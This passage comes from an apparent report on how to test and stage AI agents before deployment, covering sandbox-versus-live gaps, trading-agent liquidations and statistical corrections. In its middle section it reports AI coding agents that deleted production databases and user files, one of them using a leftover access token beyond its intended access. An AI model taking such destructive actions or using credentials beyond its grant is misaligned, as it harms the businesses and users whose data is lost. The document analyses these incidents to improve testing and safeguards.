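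Users' settings seem to have mattered more. Agents that followed recent price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Their liquidation rate was about 18%, compared with 1.4% for the rest of the fleet. The 128 liquidations were spread across 70 agents, so one badly written strategy doesn't explain them. A company that tested only its default settings could easily have missed most of the risk.

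Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their liquidation rate is about 0.7%, but if these positions were as correlated as the rest of the fleet's, the limit is closer to 4.6%. Their true rate could then be as high as the fleet's average, but it is very unlikely to be as high as 18%.

### Instructions and protective orders

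The group tried to reduce liquidations by changing the prompt to require agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their position sizes did not change. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often than those without one (5.8% against 1.2%). The paper attributes the difference to agents stating the distance mainly when they were already trading aggressively.

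A protective order, which automatically closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, worked better. It improved the result by 39 basis points per position compared with the agents' own exits, with an interval from 21 to 57, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the liquidations. The fleet lost less but was still unprofitable. If the comparison used the simulator's perfect fills, it probably overstates the order's benefit somewhat, since a real sale in a falling market can fill well below the chosen price.

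The protective order was also flawed because the software requested it only after opening the position. In one 48-hour period, the second request hit a quota, and 24 of 35 new positions went without protection. A sandbox that gives every trial a fresh account might never reach such a quota. The group proposes a single request that either opens the position and its protection together or does neither, and it calls this the most valuable change in the record.

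Most DXAP accounts were paper accounts. The simulator filled every order at the current price with no slippage and charged no funding, the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. It also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. If "twice as late" means after twice the price move, a position at five times leverage that survived a 15% fall on paper would have been liquidated live after a fall of about 10%. Earlier liquidation can reduce the loss, but it also prevents a recovery. According to the paper, real liquidations are likely to come earlier and be larger than the recorded ones.

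### A deleted database

Agents outside finance can also cause a large loss with one valid command. In late April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

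It did this in nine seconds, with an access token it had found on the user's computer. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains, as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports, and didn't know it could also delete live data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's own website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface the agent called deleted the volume at once and made the backups unavailable too. PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, because the newest copy it could still reach was three months old. Luckily, Railway eventually recovered all the data from off-site copies that it keeps for disasters.

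A sandbox would almost certainly have omitted the leftover token, because a tester would have supplied only the credentials the task needed. The agent could then have encountered the same mismatch hundreds of times and never deleted anything, because it had no means to. A sandbox with a mock deletion tool might also have missed the danger if the tester had copied the 48-hour delay from the website.

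In a similar accident that February, the missing part was a file. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by an engineer who writes as alexeyondata, describes letting a Claude Code agent run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems using a record of what exists. The record was on the engineer's old computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing systems. While it was cleaning up, the engineer copied the old record over. The agent switched to it and told Terraform to destroy everything listed, including a course platform with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too, and Amazon needed 24 hours to restore the data from a copy the engineer couldn't see.

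Developers do test for this kind of error before releasing a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data. The Decoder reports that the model still deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases where they had given it full access to their computers without a sandbox. If this happened once in a million runs, 3,000 realistic test runs would have had only a 0.3% chance of including a case. OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't give deployers the failure rate on their own systems.

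### Testing the whole system with faults

The Knight and PocketOS failures both depended on things a tester might consider outside the agent. The tester should therefore use the system as the company has installed it, with every server, credential and quota in place, but confine the final effects to a duplicate. The tester should also list everything the agent could reach, including what it isn't supposed to use, and run a few tests on every copy of the software after each update. One of the tests should be restoring a backup, because both deleted databases had backups that were unavailable when their owners needed them.

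The duplicate can be dangerous if it isn't properly separated from the live system. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster drill when the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Testers can inject faults to study some failures that are too rare to wait for. Suppose one in 500 refund requests times out, and the tester wants to know how often the agent then pays twice. 300 ordinary runs would probably include no timeouts. If the tester forces a timeout in every run and sees no double payment in 300, the rate after a timeout is below 1%. Multiplying that by the 1 in 500 chance of a timeout gives a limit of one double payment in 50,000 requests. Establishing the same limit without injected faults would take 150,000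 clean runs. The calculation covers only the faults the tester thought of. Knight's staff, for example, would have had to think of testing for a missed server.

Testers should also check how severe the injected faults are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the injector disrupts 20% of tool calls by default, then makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Only 10.5% of the disrupted calls fail for good (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 2.1% of all calls. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) has adjustable fault settings, modeled on Netflix's practice of breaking parts of its live systems to see whether the rest keeps working.

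It helps to separate the model's mistakes from those of the software around it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) does this by fixing the model's proposed actions in advance, injecting faults while the software carries them out, and then checking the target database. The database check matters because in one of the DX Research Group's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection had reported success.

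### Measuring and capping the worst cases

The results should list severe failures separately, with their number, the largest loss, and the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out, calculated from the number of independent tasks or days. Riskier settings also need separate results, because an average over all DXAP users would have hidden the 18% liquidation rate.

Even a thorough test can't rule out rare failures, so the deployer also has to limit the damage a single failure can do. The DX Research Group found that changing the software that places orders did more than any wording in the prompt, a principle it calls "mechanism over exhortation". Railway (2026) made a change of this kind after the PocketOS deletion, and now delays deletions through the older interface by 48 hours as well.

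A limit has to act before the damage happens. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit should also block the action if the safeguard fails, unlike DXAP's protective orders. The agent shouldn't be able to remove the limit, either. The engineer who lost the course platform turned on deletion protection afterward, but points out that a command can still turn it off. The engineer also no longer lets agents run any Terraform commands. A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, helps only if someone notices in time.

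With a limit on the loss from each run, the tester can use the rule of three to bound the average loss in dollars. If no run can lose more than $500, and 300 independent runs had no severe failure, the average loss from such failures is at most about $5 per run at 95% confidence. That is still more than the $4 the support agent earns on each ticket. Either 3,000 runs without a severe failure or a $50 limit would reduce the bound to 50 cents.

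## Moving from replay to small real stakes

A deployer that has capped the loss from a single run can let the agent act for real on a small scale. Traders commonly run a small live trial after replay and paper trading. Paper trading adds to replay the delays of a working data feed and events nobody could know in advance. A live trial adds real order fills, real costs and people who can gain from the agent's mistakes.

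The cheap stages should catch as many faults as they can. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes faults that the start-up found while preparing a live trading contest. Several models misread a list of prices that ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt explained the order. Others became indecisive because the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. A replay can expose faults like these for the cost of some model calls.

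A result can change between stages because the new environment handles actions differently, or because the dates are different. To separate the two causes, the tester reruns the earlier stage over the later stage's dates:

old backtest − live result = (old backtest − new backtest) + (new backtest − live result).

The two backtests differ only in their dates, so the gap between their results reflects changed conditions and any luck in the old result. The new backtest and the live trial cover the same dates, so the gap between their results mostly reflects how each environment carries out orders.

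### Two backtests and a paper account

The study by Yu and colleagues, described near the start, allows this comparison because they also backtested the 14 methods that reached paper trading, using the same dates (June 4 to September 21, 2026), settings and fees. The table gives median returns for the eight of these that are machine-learning methods.

| Test | Median return |
|---|---|
| Backtest, 2025 | 36.0% |
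| Backtest, summer 2026 | −17.4% |
| Paper trading, summer 2026 | −9.8% |

Only two of the eight stayed profitable in paper trading. The change of dates lowered the median by 53 points, while the move to the exchange's simulator raised it by almost eight. The 53-point drop is a rough measure, because the first backtest covers a year and the second less than four months. But the median had already turned negative before the move to the simulator.

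The other six methods, which used reinforcement learning or language models, all lost money in the 2025 backtest but gained in paper trading. An investor who funded only methods with a profitable backtest would have rejected all six.

Of the 14 methods, 10 earned more on paper than in the backtest over the same dates. Returns averaged 4.3 percentage points higher on paper, but almost half of that difference came from one method, built on the language model Qwen, which gained 37.8% on paper and 11.4% in the backtest. Yu and colleagues examined whether order execution explained the gap. The more elaborate language model agents took almost nine minutes on average to turn a decision into a trade, compared with 19 seconds for the machine-learning methods. But the delay and the errors in price and order size correlated only weakly, if at all, with the gap in returns.

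### Four methods with real money

On August 24, Yu and colleagues allocated real capital to four methods with high alpha in paper trading. Three were machine-learning models (LSTM, TRA and XGBoost), and the fourth was the Qwen method. Bitcoin gained 11.63% during the four-week live trial. The table shows each method's return over those weeks in all three environments, and how far the two simulations overstated the live return.

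| Method | Backtest | Paper | Live | Backtest minus live | Paper minus live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% | −1.92 | −0.15 |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% | 5.53 | 3.92 |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% | −2.81 | 1.13 |
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% | 2.46 | 6.38 |
| Average | −2.22% | −0.22% | −3.04% | 0.82 | 2.82 |
| Average ignoring signs | | | | 3.18 | 2.90 |

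No method beat Bitcoin, and three of the four did worse live than on paper. Yu and colleagues conclude that paper trading is closer to live trading than backtesting is. For returns, the advantage is small, with an average error of 2.9 points for paper trading and 3.2 for backtesting. Paper trading also overstated the live return by 2.8 points on average, while the backtests overstated it by only 0.8 because their errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

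The typical size of the error matters more when forecasting one agent's return, while the average signed error matters more when forecasting the total for many agents. Four methods are too few to settle either comparison. A 95% interval for paper trading's average overstatement runs from about −1.8 to 7.5 points, so the true average could be zero.

Paper trading had a clearer advantage on alpha, where its average error was 28.5 points, compared with 58.9 for the backtests. These figures appear to be annualized, since one method's live alpha was −284% over four weeks. Annualizing would multiply a four-week difference by about 13, making the errors look larger than they were.

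The same-date results also show that little of the shortfall came from using real money. The live accounts finished 14.7 points behind Bitcoin on average, but the paper accounts were already 11.8 points behind over the same weeks. A team with only the live results might have spent months improving its order software, which could have recovered at most the remaining 2.8 points.

The four methods had looked much better before Yu and colleagues promoted them. If the paper accounts ran without a break, they gained about 24% on average between June 4 and August 23, compared with 17% for Bitcoin, and three of the four beat Bitcoin. All four then fell behind it, even in the paper accounts. Choosing methods for their recent alpha probably selected for some luck along with any skill.

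Even the largest gap between paper and live trading, 6.4 points for Qwen, could be due to chance rather than execution. Repeated runs in Wang's study also differed by chance. A second paper account for Qwen would have shown how much two runs differ when neither uses real money.

### A price difference with two units

Yu and colleagues suggest that worse prices may explain part of the gap between paper and live trading. They write that the average difference between the intended and actual price rose from 0.31% on paper to 1.86% live. But their table of live results gives the same figures in tenths of a percent (‰), which would make the live average 0.186%, or $18.60 on a $10,000 order instead of $186.

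The smaller figure, 0.19%, is more believable than 1.86%. The three machine-learning methods traded within about 15 seconds of deciding, and at that month's volatility Bitcoin typically moved about 0.03% in that time. The other coins they could buy may swing more, but hardly enough to make 1.86% a normal difference. The text also gives errors in order size as percentages where the tables use ‰, so the percent signs are probably wrong throughout. In that case the price difference did increase sixfold, from 0.03% to 0.19%. If only the live figures are in ‰, it fell by 40%.

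In either unit, the price differences don't match the gaps in return. LSTM had the largest price difference and did slightly better live than on paper. Qwen had the smallest, yet its return dropped the most from paper to live trading.

The study also says in one place that five methods would go live and in another that four did. It reports results for four and doesn't explain what happened to a fifth. A staged trial needs to account for every agent that entered each stage, because leaving out one bad result can change an average of four a lot.

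### Seventeen days of Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena is Nof1's live trading contest for language models. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each traded leveraged cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Nof1 chose real money because paper trading can't fully reproduce execution problems and adverse selection.

A week before the contest ended, Ayan reported in *China’s DeepSeek and Alibaba’s Qwen AI Beat Rivals in Crypto Trading Contest* that two models had more than doubled their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final profits and losses.

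| Model | Return by October 27 | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +108% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +126% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +23% | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | +14% | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | nearly −60% | −62.7% |

If the contest had ended on October 27, four of the six models would have been profitable, and DeepSeek would have won. After one more week, two of those four were no longer profitable, and a different model won.

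The blog post *Zero alpha* (magnusross, 2025) simulated a strategy that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. The random strategy matched the mid-contest leader about 10% of the time, so among six independent random traders, the chance of at least one doing that well would be about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The final results also looked no better than random.

Seventeen days is also too short to show that a model lacks skill. Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, which is excellent, and normally distributed returns. Its expected return over 17 days is only 0.43 standard deviations above the risk-free return (2 × √(17/365)), so it would fall short of the risk-free return in about one contest out of three. Distinguishing it from a worthless strategy at the usual 5% significance level would take about a year, or about four years if its ratio were 1.

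Nof1 acknowledges these limits. It had seen the rankings change from one test run to another, and it says a single season has limited statistical power.

The contest was more informative about behavior and costs. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. Gemini's fees came to $1,331, nearly a quarter of its loss. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, which matched what Nof1 saw in earlier runs. The models made a decision every two or three minutes, so a short trial can provide thousands of examples of how an agent follows its instructions. But those decisions are far from independent. Claude held one Bitcoin position through 443 consecutive evaluations, which together provide little more evidence of its profitability than a single trade does.

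A later edition ran for two weeks on US technology stocks, and eight models each competed in four contests. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The 32 results are much weaker evidence than 32 independent trials would be, because they all depended on the same stocks in the same two weeks.

Qwen won the first season with only 43 trades, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In one of the later contests, it made 1,418. The market, the prompts and possibly the model version had changed, so nobody can say which caused the difference, but a deployer relying on the first season's results would have expected far fewer trades.

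ThinkAdvisor also quotes Jim Moran, whose blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, with its research and faster execution. A live trial can therefore understate an agent's value if it gives the agent poorer tools than the company would.

### Results that mix the stages

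Researchers sometimes call a test live when only its data is live. In *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), agents made one decision a day about two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, and each decision updated a simulated portfolio. This is paper trading under especially favorable conditions, because the formula for the daily return multiplies the agent's position by the price change and subtracts no trading costs. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days on streaming prices and news and found that a high score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, didn't imply better trading. A good score on a general test is therefore no reason to skip a stage.

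A company may also combine simulated and real trades in its results. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report on four agents that their company, Hygentra, ran from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions. Of these, 18% involved real orders on the Hyperliquid exchange, and the rest were simulated at live prices. The average profit across all positions was 0.05% per position after fees.

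That average combines simulated and real positions, so it could be positive even if the real ones lost money. For example, if the simulated positions earned 0.10% on average, the real ones would have lost about 0.18%. Another 0.05% of slippage per position would also wipe out the profit. A deployer needs the two groups reported separately, as Yu and colleagues did for their three stages.

The Hygentra record gives useful evidence about controls. Each agent had preset stop-losses, profit targets and a limit of five open positions, and 97.5% of the gross loss stayed within the stop-losses the agents had declared. From August 13 to 25, however, a configuration flag disabled the software that carried out stop-losses and profit targets, and six months of good behavior with working controls gave no evidence about what would happen without them.

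### The same stages for an agent

For the support agent in earlier examples, the company can begin by replaying recorded tickets in the sandbox. It can then run the agent in what software teams often call shadow mode, where the agent proposes an action for each new ticket but only the staff's action takes effect. This tests the agent on current tickets, real records and the company's own software without exposing customers to its mistakes.

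Silent running works best for the first decision on each ticket. If the agent would have asked for an order number but the employee offered a refund, the customer answers the employee, and nobody learns what the agent's question would have led to. The company shouldn't treat agreement with staff as the success rate, because staff make mistakes too. Someone should review a sample of cases where the agent and staff disagree, and some where they agree, without knowing which answer came from the agent.

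When actions require approval, the agent's proposals take effect once an employee accepts them. The customer now responds to the agent, and real tools can reject its requests. The company should score each proposal as the agent wrote it, before the employee corrects it. Otherwise the score will reflect the employee's work as well as the agent's.

Reviewers may also start approving proposals without reading them. The company can measure this by planting some bad proposals, which the software blocks even if a reviewer accepts them. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted proposals and reject 8% of the agent's own. If they catch the agent's bad proposals at the same rate and reject no good ones, about 10% of its proposals are bad. Reviewers stop 8%, and the other 2% reach customers. Without reviewers, all 10% would reach customers.

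Under limited autonomy, the agent handles a small share of tickets without approval, within limits such as a $50 maximum refund. Software should pick those tickets at random, because employees might give the agent the easy ones and make it look better than it is. Staff handle the remaining tickets as usual, which provides a comparison from the same days.

The company should also keep running the sandbox on current tickets, starting from a copy of each customer's record made when the ticket arrives. This gives a paired trial, in which the same agent attempts the same task in the sandbox and live.

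| Test | Tickets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Last year's | 80% |
| Sandbox | This month's | 74% |
| Live, limited autonomy | The same ones from this month | 69% |

In this example, the live rate is 11 points below the original sandbox score. Six of those points come from differences between the old and new tickets, and five from differences between the sandbox and live use. Making the sandbox's tools more realistic could remove some of the five points, but reducing the other six requires newer test cases.

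### Rules to set before the trial

**Sample size.** Pairing reduces the number of tickets needed to measure the gap. If d is the share of tickets on which the sandbox and live outcomes differ, then measuring the gap to within w at 95% confidence takes about

n = d × (1.96/w)².

If the outcomes differ on 15% of tickets, measuring the gap to within five points takes about 230 tickets. If the sandbox and live use had different tickets, with success rates near 75%, the same precision would take about 580 tickets in each. The formula assumes independent tickets, so the company should also set a minimum length for the trial, since even 1,000 tickets from one quiet day wouldn't show how the agent performs during a holiday rush.

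**Promotion.** Suppose the company will expand the agent's role only if it is 95% confident that the success rate is at least 70%. The table gives the number of successes the agent needs and its chance of getting them.

| Tickets | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 70% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 8% | 37% |
| 300 | 223 | 6% | 63% |
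| 1,000 | 724 | 5% | 97% |

An agent with a true rate of 75% would fail a 100-ticket trial more often than not. If the company can start with only 100 tickets, it should plan to extend the trial after an inconclusive result, and set the longer trial's pass mark in advance too.

The trial should end as soon as it reaches a limit on harm, such as any deletion of customer data or a total loss of $2,000. Good results shouldn't end it early unless the plan allows it. If the team checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first favorable result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. To avoid this, the team can wait for the planned end or use a stricter standard at each check. The record should still include a trial that stops for harm, along with its losses.

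After any change to the model, prompt, tools or configuration, the agent should go back to recorded cases and repeat the stages that the change could affect. Hygentra's disabled stop-losses are a reason to count as configuration even the settings that nobody thinks of as part of the agent. If the change was meant to fix a failed stage, the repeat needs new tickets.

An agent's share of live tickets should grow in steps, such as from 5% to 20% and then 50%, with the same harm limits at each step. A successful trial at 5% provides little evidence about the queues or price changes the agent may cause at full volume.

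## Setting the discount on a sandbox result

After a live trial, a company has two scores for the same agent, such as 78% on 1,000 sandbox tasks and 64% on 100 live ones. The sandbox score is precise but probably too high. The live score measures performance in actual use, but with only 100 tasks, chance can affect it a lot. The company needs one estimate of live performance, with a range around it.

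An evaluator could cut the sandbox score by a fixed percentage, multiply it by a separate discount factor for each of the sandbox's weaknesses, or measure the gap on tasks the agent attempted both in the sandbox and in live use.

### A fixed percentage

Harvey and Liu showed that investors' habit of halving a backtested Sharpe ratio discounts weak results too little and strong ones too much. Their replacement corrects only for selection. The Sharpe ratios of the three strategies in their main example are calculated before trading costs, so even the reduced ratios are higher than an investor would get. Anyone who uses a discount developed elsewhere has to find out which errors it covers.

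The same percentage cut to a success rate also raises the failure rate by very different amounts, depending on the starting level. Cutting successes by a fifth turns 95% into 76%, which raises the failure rate almost fivefold, from 5% to 24%. The same cut turns 40% into 32%, which raises the failure rate by only about an eighth, from 60% to 68%.

Before its first live trial, a company has little to go on except the gaps that other agents showed, such as 14 points with real customers and 24 with code maintainers. These give it a rough range, but in many fields it won't find even that. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, lists the link between simulation and reality among the quantities that current reports rarely state.

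### Multiplying separate cuts

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides an agent test into three layers and gives each a validity between 0 and 1. V₁ describes how closely the test's tasks match the ideal mix of tasks. V₂ is the agreement between simulated and real outcomes on the same tasks, and V₃ is the agreement between the grader and an independent human standard. The validity of the whole test is then at most

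V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If a test loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Someone who saw the three losses separately might think the test was about 75% valid.

The bound, which Caban calls a conceptual model and does not claim to have proved, assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose each loss is a share of tasks with misleading results. Then 70% of the tasks are sound if the same ones go wrong in all three layers, but only 25% if each layer spoils different ones. The 42% is one value in that range, and it isn't an upper limit when failures overlap. Caban discusses another kind of dependence, where one provider's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. Their shared biases can make the true validity lower than the product.

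The 42% also doesn't apply to a success rate, because none of the three factors is a ratio of live to sandbox successes. Multiplying 78% by 0.42 gives 33%, but a test that omits a third of real requests could still have the right average difficulty, so the omission might not change the success rate at all.

The product can move a score in the wrong direction. For OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, Caban sets V₁ at 0.72 because faulty grading code had understated performance by 28% on one group of tasks. Multiplying a score of 50% on those tasks by 0.72 lowers it to 36%. If the 28% is a proportion of the true score, dividing by 0.72 gives the correct figure, 69%.

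Caban doesn't calculate the product for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper, because none has a usable V₃. Three of the four benchmarks grade with a fixed rule, such as comparing databases or running tests, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. A fixed rule can be consistent and still wrong. For example, a rule that only checks for the word "Paris" will pass an answer saying Paris is not the capital of France. The other figures need care too, since the two entries for τ-bench's online shop take V₁ from its airline tasks.

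Caban suggests that a test with a product of 0.50 or less shouldn't support an important deployment decision without independent validation, and that a test at 0.30 or less needs a redesign. These are rules of thumb, but a low product is a good reason to run a paired trial.

Multiplying the cuts gives the exact live score when the tester measures each cut against the score left by the previous one. The support agent in the last example scored 80% on old tickets, 74% on new tickets in the sandbox and 69% on the same new tickets live. Its two factors are 0.925 (74/80) and 0.932 (69/74), and multiplying 80% by both gives 69%. But calculating the second factor requires live results, and a company that has those can use them more efficiently.

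### A correction measured from paired trials

Suppose a company receives 10,000 support tickets a month. Its agent attempts a random 1,000 of them in the sandbox and passes 78%. Software picks 100 of those 1,000 at random for the agent to handle live as well, and the agent succeeds on 64%.

| | Succeeds live | Fails live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the sandbox | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Fails in the sandbox | 4 | 22 | 26 |
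| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The agent passed 74% of these 100 tickets in the sandbox, compared with 78% of the full 1,000. The live sample was therefore a little harder than usual, so 64% is probably a little low.

The table shows how to adjust for this. The agent succeeded live on 81.1% of the tickets it had passed in the sandbox (60/74) and on 15.4% of those it had failed (4/26). If those rates hold for all 1,000 tickets, the live success rate is 0.78 × 81.1% + 0.22 × 15.4% = 66.6%.

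The general formula gives the same answer:

live estimate = real mean + b × (mean of all sandbox runs − sandbox mean in the pairs).

With pass-or-fail results, b is the difference between the two live rates, 81.1% − 15.4%, or about 0.66. The estimate is 64% + 0.66 × (78% − 74%) = 66.6%, a discount of 11.4 points from the sandbox score. Subtracting 64% from 78% would have given a discount of 14 points, because it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the live sample.

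The weight b comes from *PPI++* (2023), which extends a method for combining a few correct measurements with many cheap predictions. With b at 0, the estimate ignores the sandbox. With b at 1, it assumes that every extra point in the sandbox is worth an extra point live. The best value is

b = r × (s_real / s_sandbox),

where r is the correlation between sandbox and live results across the pairs, and s_real and s_sandbox are their standard deviations. In the table r is 0.6, s_real is 0.48 and s_sandbox is 0.44, which again gives 0.66.

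The correlation also determines how much precision the sandbox adds. A share r² of the variation in live results is predictable from the sandbox, and the rest isn't. With unlimited sandbox runs, only the unpredictable share would contribute to the error. If n of the N sandbox tasks also have live results,

standard error = (s_real / √n) × √(1 − (1 − n/N) r²).

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent formula for testing self-driving cars and other robots. In the example, the standard error from the 100 live tickets alone is 0.48/√100, or 4.8 points. The paired correction multiplies this by √(1 − 0.9 × 0.36), which lowers it to about 4 points and gives a 95% range of 59% to 74%.

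| Correlation | Standard error (points) | Live tickets needed for the same precision without the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 148 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 369 |

Running more sandbox tasks soon helps very little. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tasks would lower the standard error only from 3.9 to 3.8 points, while another 100 live tickets would lower it to 2.9. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where simulated data is abundant but doesn't proportionally improve knowledge of real performance.

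The formula treats b as known, but the company has to estimate it from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out when this makes the correction less accurate than the live results alone. For normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 pairs but 0.35 for ten. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide.

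Using the same pairs to estimate both b and the mean also makes the range too narrow. In one of Mani and colleagues' experiments, with 20 correct measurements, such ranges contained the true value only 87% of the time. To correct this, they estimate b on each half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, and average the two results. With 100 pairs, this raises the minimum correlation to 0.14.

### What simulation added to robot trials

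Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the paired correction, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each calculation used 60 paired trials and 700 to 2,100 additional simulated ones, with b fixed at 1.

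They tested two policies, which are programs that turn camera images into robot movements. One was a diffusion policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π₀, a general-purpose model that they had trained further on seven objects. The scores include partial credit.

| Policy | Correlation | Real score in the pairs | Simulated score in the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
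| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 24.6% | 18.8% | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 82.5% | 82.0% | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 98.3% | 93.2% | None |

In the last row, the simulator's average was only about five points off, but more simulation didn't make the estimate more precise. The robot nearly always succeeded, so its real results hardly varied, and the simulator couldn't predict the few exceptions. The gap between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did. A lower b would have kept the simulator from adding noise, but wouldn't have made its results any more informative. Sandbox tests of agents that succeed on 98% of live tasks are likely to have the same problem.

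Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation by averaging 20 simulated attempts, from slightly different positions, for each real starting position. A company can do something similar by running each sandbox ticket several times. If two sandbox runs of the same ticket correlate at 0.7, averaging five runs raises the correlation with the live result from 0.60 to 0.69. The extra runs take few resources, but they reduce the standard error in the ticket example by only about 0.3 points.

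### When the correction should raise the score

The simulator scored the diffusion policy 5.8 points too low in the pairs, so adding that to the policy's average of about 17.5% over all the simulated objects gives a corrected estimate of about 23%. The score was too low even though the researchers had adjusted the simulated lighting to make the policies perform as well as possible. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a failed grasp could earn a quarter of the credit in a real attempt but not in a simulated one.

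An agent's sandbox can also be too harsh. It may have a faulty grader, inject timeouts more often than they occur on real servers, or include simulated customers who leave out information that real ones would give. If the paired live results are better than the sandbox results, the company should raise its estimate by the same formula, because it will reject some good agents if it only lowers scores.

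But the increase should come from a random sample of live results. Developers have a reason to excuse failed sandbox trials, and if they remove the unfair failures but never look for undeserved passes, the score will rise whether or not the increase is justified.

A sandbox can underestimate an agent on hard tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones, as Seshadri and colleagues found with simulated customers. Like Zhou and colleagues, they measure a simulator's accuracy by its calibration error, which averages the size of the gap across levels of difficulty and ignores its direction. A calibration error of 15 points is therefore not a reason for a company to subtract 15 points from a sandbox result.

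When the gap depends on difficulty, the overall discount depends on the mix of tasks. In the earlier example with easy, moderate and hard requests, 60% of requests were easy and the sandbox overstated success with people by ten points. If the mix changes to 20% easy, 40% moderate and 40% hard, the sandbox predicts 47% and the rate with people is 45%. Subtracting the old ten points would then give a worse forecast than subtracting nothing. The company should keep a separate correction for each difficulty level and weight the corrections by the current mix.

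### From a raw score to a decision

The company with 10,000 tickets a month tested 20 configurations of its agent on 300 old tickets and chose the best, which scored 84%. If the configurations were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 4.5 points above the true rate. The company therefore uses the 78% that the winner scored on the 1,000 new tickets, which played no part in the choice. The paired correction then lowers this to 66.6%, with a range from 59% to 74%.

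The live trial covered 100 tickets, and the company wants the agent to handle 100 times as many. The agent passes some questions to staff, who would answer more slowly at that volume. In a sandbox with realistic limits on staff time, the full volume lowered the success rate by three percentage points. Nobody has checked that result against a real month, so the company allows for a loss of zero to six points. The estimate becomes 63.6%, with a range from 53% to 74%. The company shouldn't call this range a 95% interval, because the bottom of it now depends partly on judgment.

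Each ticket the agent resolves saves the company $5, and each one it fails to resolve costs $4 because an employee has to apologize and start again. Running the agent costs 50 cents a ticket. If the agent's success rate is p, the profit per ticket is 5p − 4(1 − p) − 0.50, or 9p − 4.50 dollars, so the agent breaks even at a success rate of 50%.

| Step | Success rate | Range | Profit per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
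| Best of 20 configurations | 84% | | $3.10 |
| Same agent on new tickets | 78% | | $2.50 |
| After the paired correction | 66.6% | 59–74% | $1.50 ($0.80 to $2.20) |
| After allowing for full volume | 63.6% | 53–74% | $1.20 ($0.30 to $2.20) |

The success rate falls by about a quarter from the first row to the last, and the profit falls by 60%.

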